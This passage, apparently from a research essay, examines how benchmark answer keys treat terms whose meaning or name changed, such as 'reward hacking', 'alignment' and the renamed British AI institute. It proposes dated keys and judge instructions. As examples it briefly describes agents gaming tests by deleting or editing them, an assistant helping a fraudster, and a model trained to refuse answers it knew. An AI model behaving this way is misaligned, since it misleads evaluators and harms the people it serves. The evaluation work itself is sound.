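The effect on a model's total score is much smaller than these rates, because most questions are not time-sensitive. GPT-4o mini had the highest misleading rate, 24% on Natural Questions, but that comes to about 2.5% of the whole set.

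The drift score of 64% for BoolQ also looks too high. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o mini matched the current answer 77.8% of the time and the answer key 73.3% of the time. These add up to 151%, so the model must have matched both on at least 51% of the questions, and on those the key and the current answer must agree. At most 49% of the key could then be outdated. A language model decided which answers matched, and may have been inconsistent. Human reviewers also found only about 90% of a sample of the retrieved answers accurate. The study is good evidence that many time-sensitive answers had gone out of date, but the individual percentages are rough.

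BoolQ's questions normally come with a passage, and including it made models more likely to give the old answers. GPT-4o mini agreed with current facts more often than with BoolQ's answer key by 4 percentage points without the passage, but agreed with the key more often by 15 points when the passage was included. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as the passage misleading the model. But if a question asks what a passage means, the older answer may be right, as it would be for a 2016 passage about reward hacking.

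### Measuring the opposite error

The same study shows how updating an old answer key could lower a model's score. Llama 3.1 8B matched the old key on 70% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and gave the current answer on 57.6%. On 7.6% of the questions, its answer was current but wrong under the old key, so it matched both keys on 50% and only the old key on 20%. With an updated key, Llama would gain 7.6 points and lose 20.

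This doesn't show that the updated key would be unfair to Llama. BoolQ's key dates from 2019, and some of the facts may have changed long before Llama's training text ended. To measure the unfairness, a researcher would have to know what was correct at each model's own cutoff:

cutoff penalty = (answers that were correct at the model's cutoff but that the key fails) / (all answers)

This is like the misleading rate, except that it uses the state of affairs at the model's cutoff instead of the present one. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 80 about stable terms and 20 about terms whose meanings changed between two models' cutoffs. Suppose also that the models do equally well on the stable terms and differ only in which sense of the changed terms they prefer.

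| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable questions answered correctly | 64 | 64 |
| Changed terms given the former sense | 15 | 3 |
| Changed terms given the current sense | 3 | 15 |
| Score with a current key | 67 | 79 |
| Score with a key dated to each model's cutoff | 79 | 79 |
| Cutoff penalty | 15% | 0% |

The newer model appears to be 12 points better when both models are graded with a current key, but they score the same when each is graded with a key that matches its training cutoff. The newer model's cutoff penalty is zero because the three former senses it gave were already out of date at its cutoff.

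The gap is 12 points rather than 15 because the older model earns three marks under the current key that it loses under the dated key, for answers that use a sense not yet current at its cutoff. Marking those answers wrong in practice would be strange, since they are correct today.

The calculation also depends on which cutoff the researcher uses. Anthropic gave two cutoff dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the British institute changed its name between them. If Sonnet 4.5 answered "the AI Safety Institute", the answer would count towards its cutoff penalty under the earlier date but not under the later one. The calculation is harder for "reward hacking", because nobody can say on which day the wider sense became correct.

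### Checking whether a question favours newer models

A newer model may score higher on terms whose meanings have changed simply because it is better overall. Exam designers face a similar problem when one group does worse than another on a particular question. They check for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group.

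A common way to express this starts from the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding one term allows for DIF:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − b + δ × newer × changed

Here p is the chance that a model answers correctly, θ is its ability and b is the question's difficulty. "Newer" is 1 for models trained after the term changed and 0 for the others, and "changed" is 1 for questions about changed terms. δ is the advantage that newer models have on those questions after accounting for ability. The formula uses the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits.

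The two invented models each get 64 of the 80 stable questions right, so their ability on those questions is equal. On the changed terms, the older model gets 3 right and 17 wrong under the current key, while the newer one gets 15 right and 5 wrong. The newer model's odds of a correct answer on these terms are 17 times as high, so δ is log(17), or about 2.8 logits.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, used a similar test to check whether models released after September 2024 were better at hard programming problems than their general ability would predict. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, then held that estimate fixed when they analyzed the hard ones. The newer models had an advantage of about 0.40 logits, enough to raise their success rate on hard problems from roughly 18% to 25%. For terminology, a researcher could estimate ability from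 terms whose meanings are stable, hold it fixed, and compare how models trained before and after each change in meaning handle the changed terms. The models would have to be grouped by training cutoff rather than release date, since the two can be many months apart.

This test needs many more than two models. Meng and colleagues had 66, of which only 14 came out before their dividing date. Each renaming also has its own dividing date, which is February 2025 for the British institute's new name and June 2025 for the American center's first new name. A renaming can be tested only if some of the models were trained before it and some after.

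The questions about stable terms need checking too, because DIF can be very common. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant DIF relative to English in an average of 48.3% of the tested questions in a multilingual mathematics set. If half the questions about stable terms also favoured newer models, the same pattern for "reward hacking" would be weak evidence about the change in its meaning.

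A few such questions can still affect comparisons between models with similar scores. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions that favoured some families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal ability. They then rescored the models using the half of each test with the least DIF. The overall rankings hardly changed. But the researchers also looked at pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. On four of the five tests, 31% to 47% of these pairs swapped places, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random halves of the same length and similar content.

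Zheng and Yang warn that a large difference between families does not show that a question is unfair. Research on school tests supports them. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics questions. Many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. Likewise, a question that favours models trained after February 2025 works as intended if it is meant to test which models know the institute's new name.

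### Do judge models impose the usage they learned?

Judge models have their own training cutoffs, so a judge might reject a new name because its training data contains only the old one. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes this risk with a hypothetical judge that prefers an answer based on outdated COVID-19 guidelines. No published study seems to have tested this risk by varying the judge's cutoff.

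The nearest evidence comes from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 judge models with deliberately false reference answers. The judges were supposed to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, even when the reference contradicted what they had learned, but they often rejected matching answers. In one example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper was changed from Gianluigi Buffon to another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. With plausible substitutes like this, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the question set, and with random names it fell by 27 to 49 points.

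The problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched what the judge had learned in training, which is good evidence that the judges were relying on that knowledge. A GPT-4o judge that learned only the name "the AI Safety Institute" might therefore reject "the AI Security Institute" even when the answer key uses the new name. But the effect was weaker for facts that change quickly, perhaps because judges are less confident about them. GPT-5 also lost less than 3 points in every comparison, so the risk may be small with strong judges.

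*Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic. It found in a small check of 50 examples that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging, and suggests that stronger models might make the problem worse. It bases that suggestion on how GPT-5.2 answered questions when the supplied text contradicted the model's knowledge. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they tested GPT-5 as a judge, although GPT-5 is an earlier model.

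Judges may also be too lenient towards outdated answers. Pęzik and colleagues, who estimated cutoffs by asking models about news events, warn that a judge could give a false answer a high score because it is reasonable given the model's training data. For example, if asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model trained before his death on 21 March 2025 might reply that he was still alive.

A label can bias a judge in the other direction. In *The Silent Judge*, Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between pairs of responses. Both tended to favour responses labelled as new over those labelled as old. Most evaluations don't show the judge such labels, but naming the models might have the same effect, since a judge could work out which was older.

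Judges can do much better when they can see the relevant dates. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested them on internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. An answer citing the old document was right only if that date fell before the replacement. The four main judges accepted nearly all the answers that were right for their date. But one open model in the pilot study flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date.

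These judges had both documents and their publication dates, so they did not have to remember when anything changed. They did worse when given extra information that was incomplete. In 24 cases, Shah and colleagues gave them a record that wrongly listed the old document as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the documents alone, but only one with the record. A judge given a list of organisations that still had the British institute's old name might well make the same mistake.

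The evidence on questions about the past is mixed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) compared a judge model with a legal expert on 192 answers about statutes. They agreed least on questions about the law before an amendment (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and most on questions about amendments made after the models' cutoffs (0.82). The difference is modest and the sample is small, and the judge showed little overall bias towards high or low scores.

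Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a much larger effect when judges had no reference answer and had to be very strict. The judges graded answers to questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, and of present-day ones. At the strictest setting, they accepted 13–45% of correct answers about former states and 54–92% of correct answers about present-day states. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was above 98%.

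The researchers used these verdicts as rewards to train other models, which could answer a question or say "I don't know". Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse 98% of the questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. Verdicts from judges at their default threshold, or from a judge that could see the reference answer, caused no such loss of correct answers.

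The judges' cutoffs can't explain this, since the Ottoman Empire ended long before any of them. But the experiment shows that a judge's doubts about a whole category can change how a model behaves. If a developer trained a model with a judge that doubted former names, the model might learn to avoid "the AI Safety Institute" even when a user asked about 2024, though nobody has tested this.

### Do tests of AI safety knowledge depend on changed terms?

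A limited search found no published question set on AI safety or alignment whose answer key depends on a term that has changed meaning. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search found few question sets on either topic.

The closest evaluation was in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI affects models trained on it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write multiple-choice questions based on documents about AI risk. Each question describes a short scenario and offers an aligned and a misaligned action, such as respecting or exploiting human oversight. The questions test what a model would choose to do, so a model could answer them without knowing any definition of "alignment".

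The researchers also instructed Claude to leave out AI systems that share the values of evil humans. Such systems could be aligned in Christiano's sense but not in Soares and Fallenstein's, so excluding them made the key depend less on which sense of "alignment" a reader prefers.

Someone could easily write a question whose answer depends on the sense of the term. For example, a test might ask, "Does reward hacking happen while a model is being trained or while it is being used?" The correct answer would be "while it is being trained" in a key based on the 2016 literature, but might be "while it is being used" in one based on METR's work in 2025. Whichever answer a model gave, it could explain the concept well and still lose the mark.

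### When is it fair to fail outdated usage?

It is reasonable for an evaluation of current knowledge to mark outdated names wrong. If someone copies an outdated name from a model's answer into a letter, the letter is wrong even if the name was correct when the model was trained. A company choosing a model to help write letters should want a score that reflects such mistakes.

The case for marking a model down is stronger when it can look up the answer. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests whether agents notice recent changes, such as a person's death. Every event in the test happened after the models' cutoffs, but the models had a search tool and were told to look for newer information. A model that relies on its memory here has failed to search when it could have.

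Suppose an evaluator instead wants to test whether a model understands why a high score on a proxy can be bad for the real goal. A model that explains this with a boat collecting powerups understands it as well as one that describes a coding agent deleting tests. If the answer key requires the coding agent example, the score partly depends on when the model's training text ended.

In that case, it makes more sense to judge the answer by what was correct at the model's cutoff. A grading prompt in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) applies a similar rule to predictions. The grader receives the true date of an event and a cutoff date. If the event happened after the cutoff, the grader must mark even the true date as wrong, because nobody could have known it at the cutoff.

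Dated keys have drawbacks, however. Two models with different cutoffs may get the same score for giving different answers, so the scores don't show which model would be more useful today. A developer could also raise its model's score by stating an early cutoff, since more outdated answers would then count as correct. And a model's cutoff doesn't explain every failure to use a newer term. Many of the models that Phan and Nguyen asked about Vietnam's provinces had the newer information but didn't use it.

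The type of drift matters as much as the purpose of the test. An official renaming has one current answer, so a test of current knowledge can fairly mark the old name wrong. "Reward hacking" still has its training sense in 2026, so an answer key that rejects that sense without specifying another is wrong, even in a test of current knowledge. The same is true of a key that accepts only the newer, product-related sense of "alignment". In both cases, the model deserves the mark whatever its training cutoff.

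If all 20 changed terms in the invented test were renamed organisations, a company that needed current names would be right to prefer the model that scored 79 over the one that scored 67. But a researcher could not conclude from the 12-point gap that the newer model understands AI safety better, because the two models did equally well on everything else.

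## How should questions about changing terms be written and scored?

Anyone who writes a question about a changing term has to decide what the question should measure. It can test currency (whether a model can identify the name or sense in use on a given date), understanding (whether it grasps the idea behind the term) or historical reading (whether it can work out what the term meant in an older text).

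Each purpose needs its own answer key and score. *RAG or Learning?* (2026), a study of how models cope with changing facts, separates questions about events before 2024 from questions about January 2024 to October 2025. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) changed the year in questions about medical guidelines so that the answer came from an older guideline. The models' accuracy on these questions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the originals. A model that does well on current usage may therefore still misread an old text.

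### Fixing the date or the sense

Words like "currently" leave the model to guess the date. The prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) avoids this by asking for an answer "as of" a stated year and defining "now" and "latest" as that year. But a year is too coarse for many renamings. The British institute had two official names in February 2025 alone, so the question needs a full date. The date should go in the question itself, because models often ignored a date in the system prompt when answering questions about Vietnam's provinces.

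Whoever writes the answer key also needs evidence for the chosen date. The American center became CAISSI between 29 September and 12 October 2026, so a question about its name on 5 October needs a document from that week to support the answer.

When a term has two current senses, a short passage can show which one the question is about. A question about "reward hacking" could include this passage: "The agent deleted the failing tests, and its reviewer complained that it had reward-hacked. Nobody was training the agent at the time." Only the wider sense of the term fits here, because the agent was not being trained.

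### What goes into a dated key?

A dated answer key lists each answer that has ever been correct, when it was correct, and the evidence. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a similar key for evolveQA, a test based on announcements from the cloud computing services AWS and Azure and on World Health Organization reports of disease outbreaks. They prepared each model's key using only documents published up to its training cutoff. One question is how many AWS regions offer Amazon Kendra, a search service. The answer rose from 4 to 5 and then to 7, so the number a model should give depends on its training cutoff.

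Nakshatri and colleagues call this superseding knowledge, because each new number makes the previous one wrong. They contrast it with additive knowledge, such as the ways Kendra can find out which documents a user may see. Amazon added more ways over time, and the older ones still worked. A renaming is like superseding knowledge, while the senses of "reward hacking" are more like additive knowledge.

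With a dated key, an evaluator can sort answers into four outcomes:

- Current: the answer was correct on the date in the question.
- Formerly correct: it was correct earlier, but not on that date.
- Both senses distinguished: it gives the older and newer usage and explains which is which.
- Never correct: it matches nothing in the key for any date.

Phan and Nguyen used similar labels to score answers about Vietnamese addresses: correct, outdated, both and other. Their "both" covers any answer that names both provinces. For terminology, it's better to require the model to say which name is current. If it lists two names without doing so, I would count the answer as formerly correct, because a reader could easily pick the old name. Refusals should be counted separately, since a model that declines to answer hasn't misled anyone.

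A question about the past needs a further label for answers that are too new. "AI Security Institute" is the wrong name for 2024, but it would be odd to label it "never correct", because the name was adopted later.

### Why should formerly correct answers have their own column?

An evaluator might be tempted to give half a mark for a formerly correct answer and publish one average. In this invented example, two very different models then get the same score:

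| | Current | Formerly correct | Never correct | Score with half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 0 | 60 |

Model B would probably improve a lot with newer text or a search tool. Model A's errors are unrelated to the date, so newer text might not help.

Real results show the same problem on a smaller scale. On evolveQA's questions about Azure, Llama 3.1 8B was right 17.6% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 18.2%, but 48% of Llama's answers had never been right, compared with 35% of Claude's. (The two models had slightly different sets of questions because their cutoffs differ.) The accuracy figures alone would make the models look almost equally good.

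With separate counts, an evaluator can also calculate the cutoff penalty just by checking which formerly correct answers were still correct at the model's cutoff.

### A worked item for the renamed institute

Question: "On 1 November 2026, what was the full official name of the British government institute that tests the most capable AI models?"

| Answer | Correct from | Correct until | Evidence |
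|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 14 February 2025 | The government's register of organisations |
| AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | Still correct in November 2026 | The government's announcement, and a letter from the institute's directors |

| Sample answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "The AI Security Institute." | Current |
| "The AI Safety Institute." | Formerly correct |
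| "The AI Security Institute, which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025." | Both distinguished |
| "The National AI Testing Agency." | Never correct |

The question asks for the full name because "AISI" abbreviates both names. If the date were 1 December 2024, the current answer under the same key would be "AI Safety Institute".

A harder case is "As of my last update in 2024, it was the AI Safety Institute", which is literally true. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) faced many answers like this when they built FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, many with answers that change. They scored answers in two ways. Relaxed scoring mainly checks whether the main answer is right, while strict scoring requires every claim to be accurate and up to date. A model that gave the number of United Nations members "as of" September 2021 passed only the relaxed version, because it was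 unclear whether the number still held. The institute's name has changed, so the answer is formerly correct however carefully the model words it. The evaluator could still record the warning, since it gives the user a reason to check.

### A worked item for "reward hacking"

Question: "How did AI researchers use the term 'reward hacking' on 1 November 2026? Describe one established meaning and give an example."

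| Sense | Early evidence | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds a way to earn a high reward that the designers did not want | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, August 2026 |
| A model cheats on a task or test, whether or not anyone is training it | METR, June 2025 | Rogero's survey, 2026 |

| Sample answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "A system learns to exploit a flaw in its reward, like a boat that circles to collect points." | Current |
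| "An agent games a test instead of doing the work, for example by editing the test." | Current |
| "It first meant exploiting a bad reward in training. People now also use it for agents that cheat when there is no reward." | Both distinguished |
| "Criminals break into an account and steal loyalty points." | Never correct |

The older sense is still in use, so no answer here has gone from correct to incorrect. A model with an early cutoff therefore loses no points for giving the older sense.

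Suppose a model defines reward hacking, then adds that an agent editing its tests is *not* reward hacking, because nobody is rewarding the agent. METR's usage contradicts this, but Steven Byrnes made much the same argument in 2025. The key's author should give credit for the definition and record the added claim separately, since specialists disagree about it.

### A worked item for "alignment"

Question: "A fraudster runs an AI assistant that willingly writes letters to help him cheat pensioners. Is the assistant 'aligned', as people used the word on 1 November 2026? Say what you mean by 'aligned'."

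| Accepted verdict | Sense | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the fraudster | It tries to do what its operator wants | Christiano, April 2018 |
| Not aligned | It reliably pursues beneficial goals | Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014 |
| Not aligned | It is helpful, honest and harmless | Askell and colleagues, 2021 |

| Sample answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "Yes, with its operator, because it is trying to do what he wants." | Current |
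| "No. An aligned assistant would be harmless, and this one helps to rob people." | Current |
| "It is aligned with the fraudster's wishes, but not in the sense of being harmless." | Both distinguished |
| "No, because the word applies only to machines smarter than people." | Never correct |

The last answer fails because Stuart Russell was already writing about relatively unintelligent systems in 2014. The question asks for the meaning as well as a "yes" or "no", because either answer is right under some sense of the term and can't be scored alone.

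This key is less complete than the other two because it shows only when people introduced each sense. An evaluator would also need a 2026 text for each one to confirm it was still in use.

### Multiple choice or free answers?

The format of a question can change the result as much as the wording of the answer key. On evolveQA, the 12 models correctly answered 53% to 76% of questions about changing facts in multiple choice, but only 12% to 51% when they wrote their own answers. In 32% to 45% of cases, depending on the subject, a model wrote an outdated answer but chose the current one from a list. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had the newer facts but had difficulty recalling them.

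Part of the gap arises because multiple choice makes most questions easier. The format raised the accuracy of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 36 percentage points both on changing facts about AWS and on AWS facts that had not changed. On Azure, it helped more with changing facts, raising accuracy by 47 points, compared with 28 points on facts that had not changed.

Free-form answers better show the usage a person will see, while multiple-choice questions can show whether a model can identify usage that it doesn't produce on its own. A test of whether a model's usage is up to date could include both formats and score them separately.

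Multiple-choice questions should include the answer that used to be correct as an option. When Nakshatri and colleagues looked only at questions with outdated facts among the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on AWS and disease outbreaks was about 15% lower than on the full set. For "reward hacking", the question would also need an option that accepts both senses, or a passage that fits only one sense.

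### Control items

Nakshatri and colleagues also tested the models on about 1,200 questions about unchanged facts from the same subjects, to separate the effect of change from general ability. The models generally did worse on the changing facts, by up to 31 percentage points when they wrote their own answers.

For "AI safety", the controls should include both stable technical terms and unchanged names that a model might wrongly update. The International AI Safety Report kept its title in 2026, so a model that calls it the "International AI Security Report" has learned to replace "safety" with "security" instead of learning which organisations changed their names.

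Test writers also need to check whether a question contains its own answer. Phan and Nguyen found 779 items in which a model could copy the name of the new ward from the old address, and left them out of their comparison of changed and unchanged places. The question "Which institute replaced 'Safety' with 'Security' in its name?" has the same fault because it includes the new word.

### Instructions for judge models

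A judge model needs the full answer key, with each answer dated and the older ones marked as outdated. Nakshatri and colleagues gave their judge both current and earlier answers and asked it to label each response as current, outdated or incorrect. In a small check, its labels matched human labels about 96% of the time.

The reference definition should separate what an answer must include from what it may include. For "reward hacking", an answer must mention a high score or apparent success that somebody did not intend. It may mention training, coding agents or boats. Instructions for the judge could read:

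> The question is about usage on 1 November 2026. The key lists two senses that were both in use then. Accept a clear statement of either, and do not deduct marks for leaving out the other. If the answer mentions both, check whether it explains the difference. Follow the key even if you disagree with it.

Lee and colleagues found that judges sometimes trust their own knowledge over the reference answer. The last instruction is meant to prevent this, but it may not be enough.

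Answers that mention both old and new usage need the most checking. When an answer named both the old and the new province, Phan and Nguyen's scoring program went by whichever came first. Human readers often disagreed with the program, for instance when a long explanation began with the old province but settled on the new one. *BlindToChange* also found that answers naming the former office holder alongside a note about the change were the hardest to judge. For one type of question, it deliberately made such answers 85% of the accepted responses that people checked. A terminology test should also include a large share of difficult answers in its human checks, because a random sample might contain few of them.

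### When should a question be revised or retired?

Jiang and colleagues found that answer keys go out of date, and current answers are eventually scored as wrong. For FreshQA, Vu and colleagues recorded the year each answer last changed and a date for its next review. They excluded questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

Questions about terminology would benefit from review dates too. The proposal for a new American legal definition of "Super Intelligence" was due by 28 November 2026, so a question about the term's official meaning needs a review after that date.

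Regular updates depend on people continuing to do the work. On its page, the FreshLLMs project promised new versions of FreshQA "weekly or upon request" and kept links to the old ones. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists versions up to 6 May 2025, with a gap of nearly seven weeks at the start of that year. Regular updates to another test, RealTime QA, stopped in December 2023, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

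*EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents, is to be updated only once a year because new questions are expensive and suitable new facts are scarce. Any question that most leading models can answer without searching will be dropped. In a terminology test, that rule would remove a question about the institute's new name once most leading models had learned it. A better approach is to keep such questions as a check on older models and add questions about newer changes to tell recent models apart.

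San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list "semantic drift", a change in the meaning of a task or its labels, as a possible reason to withdraw a test. They distinguish full withdrawal from partial withdrawal, in which the developers repair the test and keep its valid parts. They also recommend visible version numbers and an explanation of how to read earlier results.

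Question writers can handle most changes in terminology by updating the question or its answer key. If the British institute changes its name again, for example, they can close one row of the key and add another. They should retire a question if its wording no longer refers to one thing, or if specialists cannot agree on which answers to accept.

Saving the models' answers makes it much easier to correct the scoring later. On 23 October 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026), a test based on Australian clinical policy, corrected its key for a question about acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, then rescored the saved answers without running any model again. It also warns readers not to compare scores between versions that mark some questions differently.

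### What does a dated key cost?

Finding evidence for each date takes the most work. In medicine, researchers can compare official guidelines. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses both versions of a guideline to pair each earlier recommendation with its replacement. Nobody publishes numbered versions of what "alignment" means, so whoever writes the answer key has to search papers, company reports and forum posts for examples.

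Language models can do some of this work cheaply. Nakshatri and colleagues used one to build evolveQA for about $400. But when they checked 100 questions by hand, 20 failed at least one quality test, and about 8% of the answers in the key were wrong. An author testing a few dozen terms could check every item.

Experts will also disagree. Yudkowsky and Christiano would draw the boundaries of "alignment" differently, and a test shouldn't try to settle which of them is right. Several specialists should label sample answers independently before anyone uses the answer key. If they disagree, the question writer can accept both views or drop the question.

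Another problem with a generous key is that a model that has never learned the wider sense of "reward hacking" gets full marks on the worked item. A model that offers only a vague remark about "getting a good score the wrong way" might too. Testing whether a model has learned the wider sense requires a separate question, such as the passage about the deleted tests.

Another option is to write yes-or-no questions in pairs and give a model credit only if it answers both correctly. One could be "Do some researchers call it reward hacking when an agent cheats and nobody is training it?", and the other "Do all researchers restrict reward hacking to training?" The right answers are yes and no. Pairing helps because some models often answer "yes" even when the answer is no. On evolveQA's unchanged facts, Gemma 3 4B answered "yes" to about 81% of questions where that was correct, and to about 63%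 where it was not.
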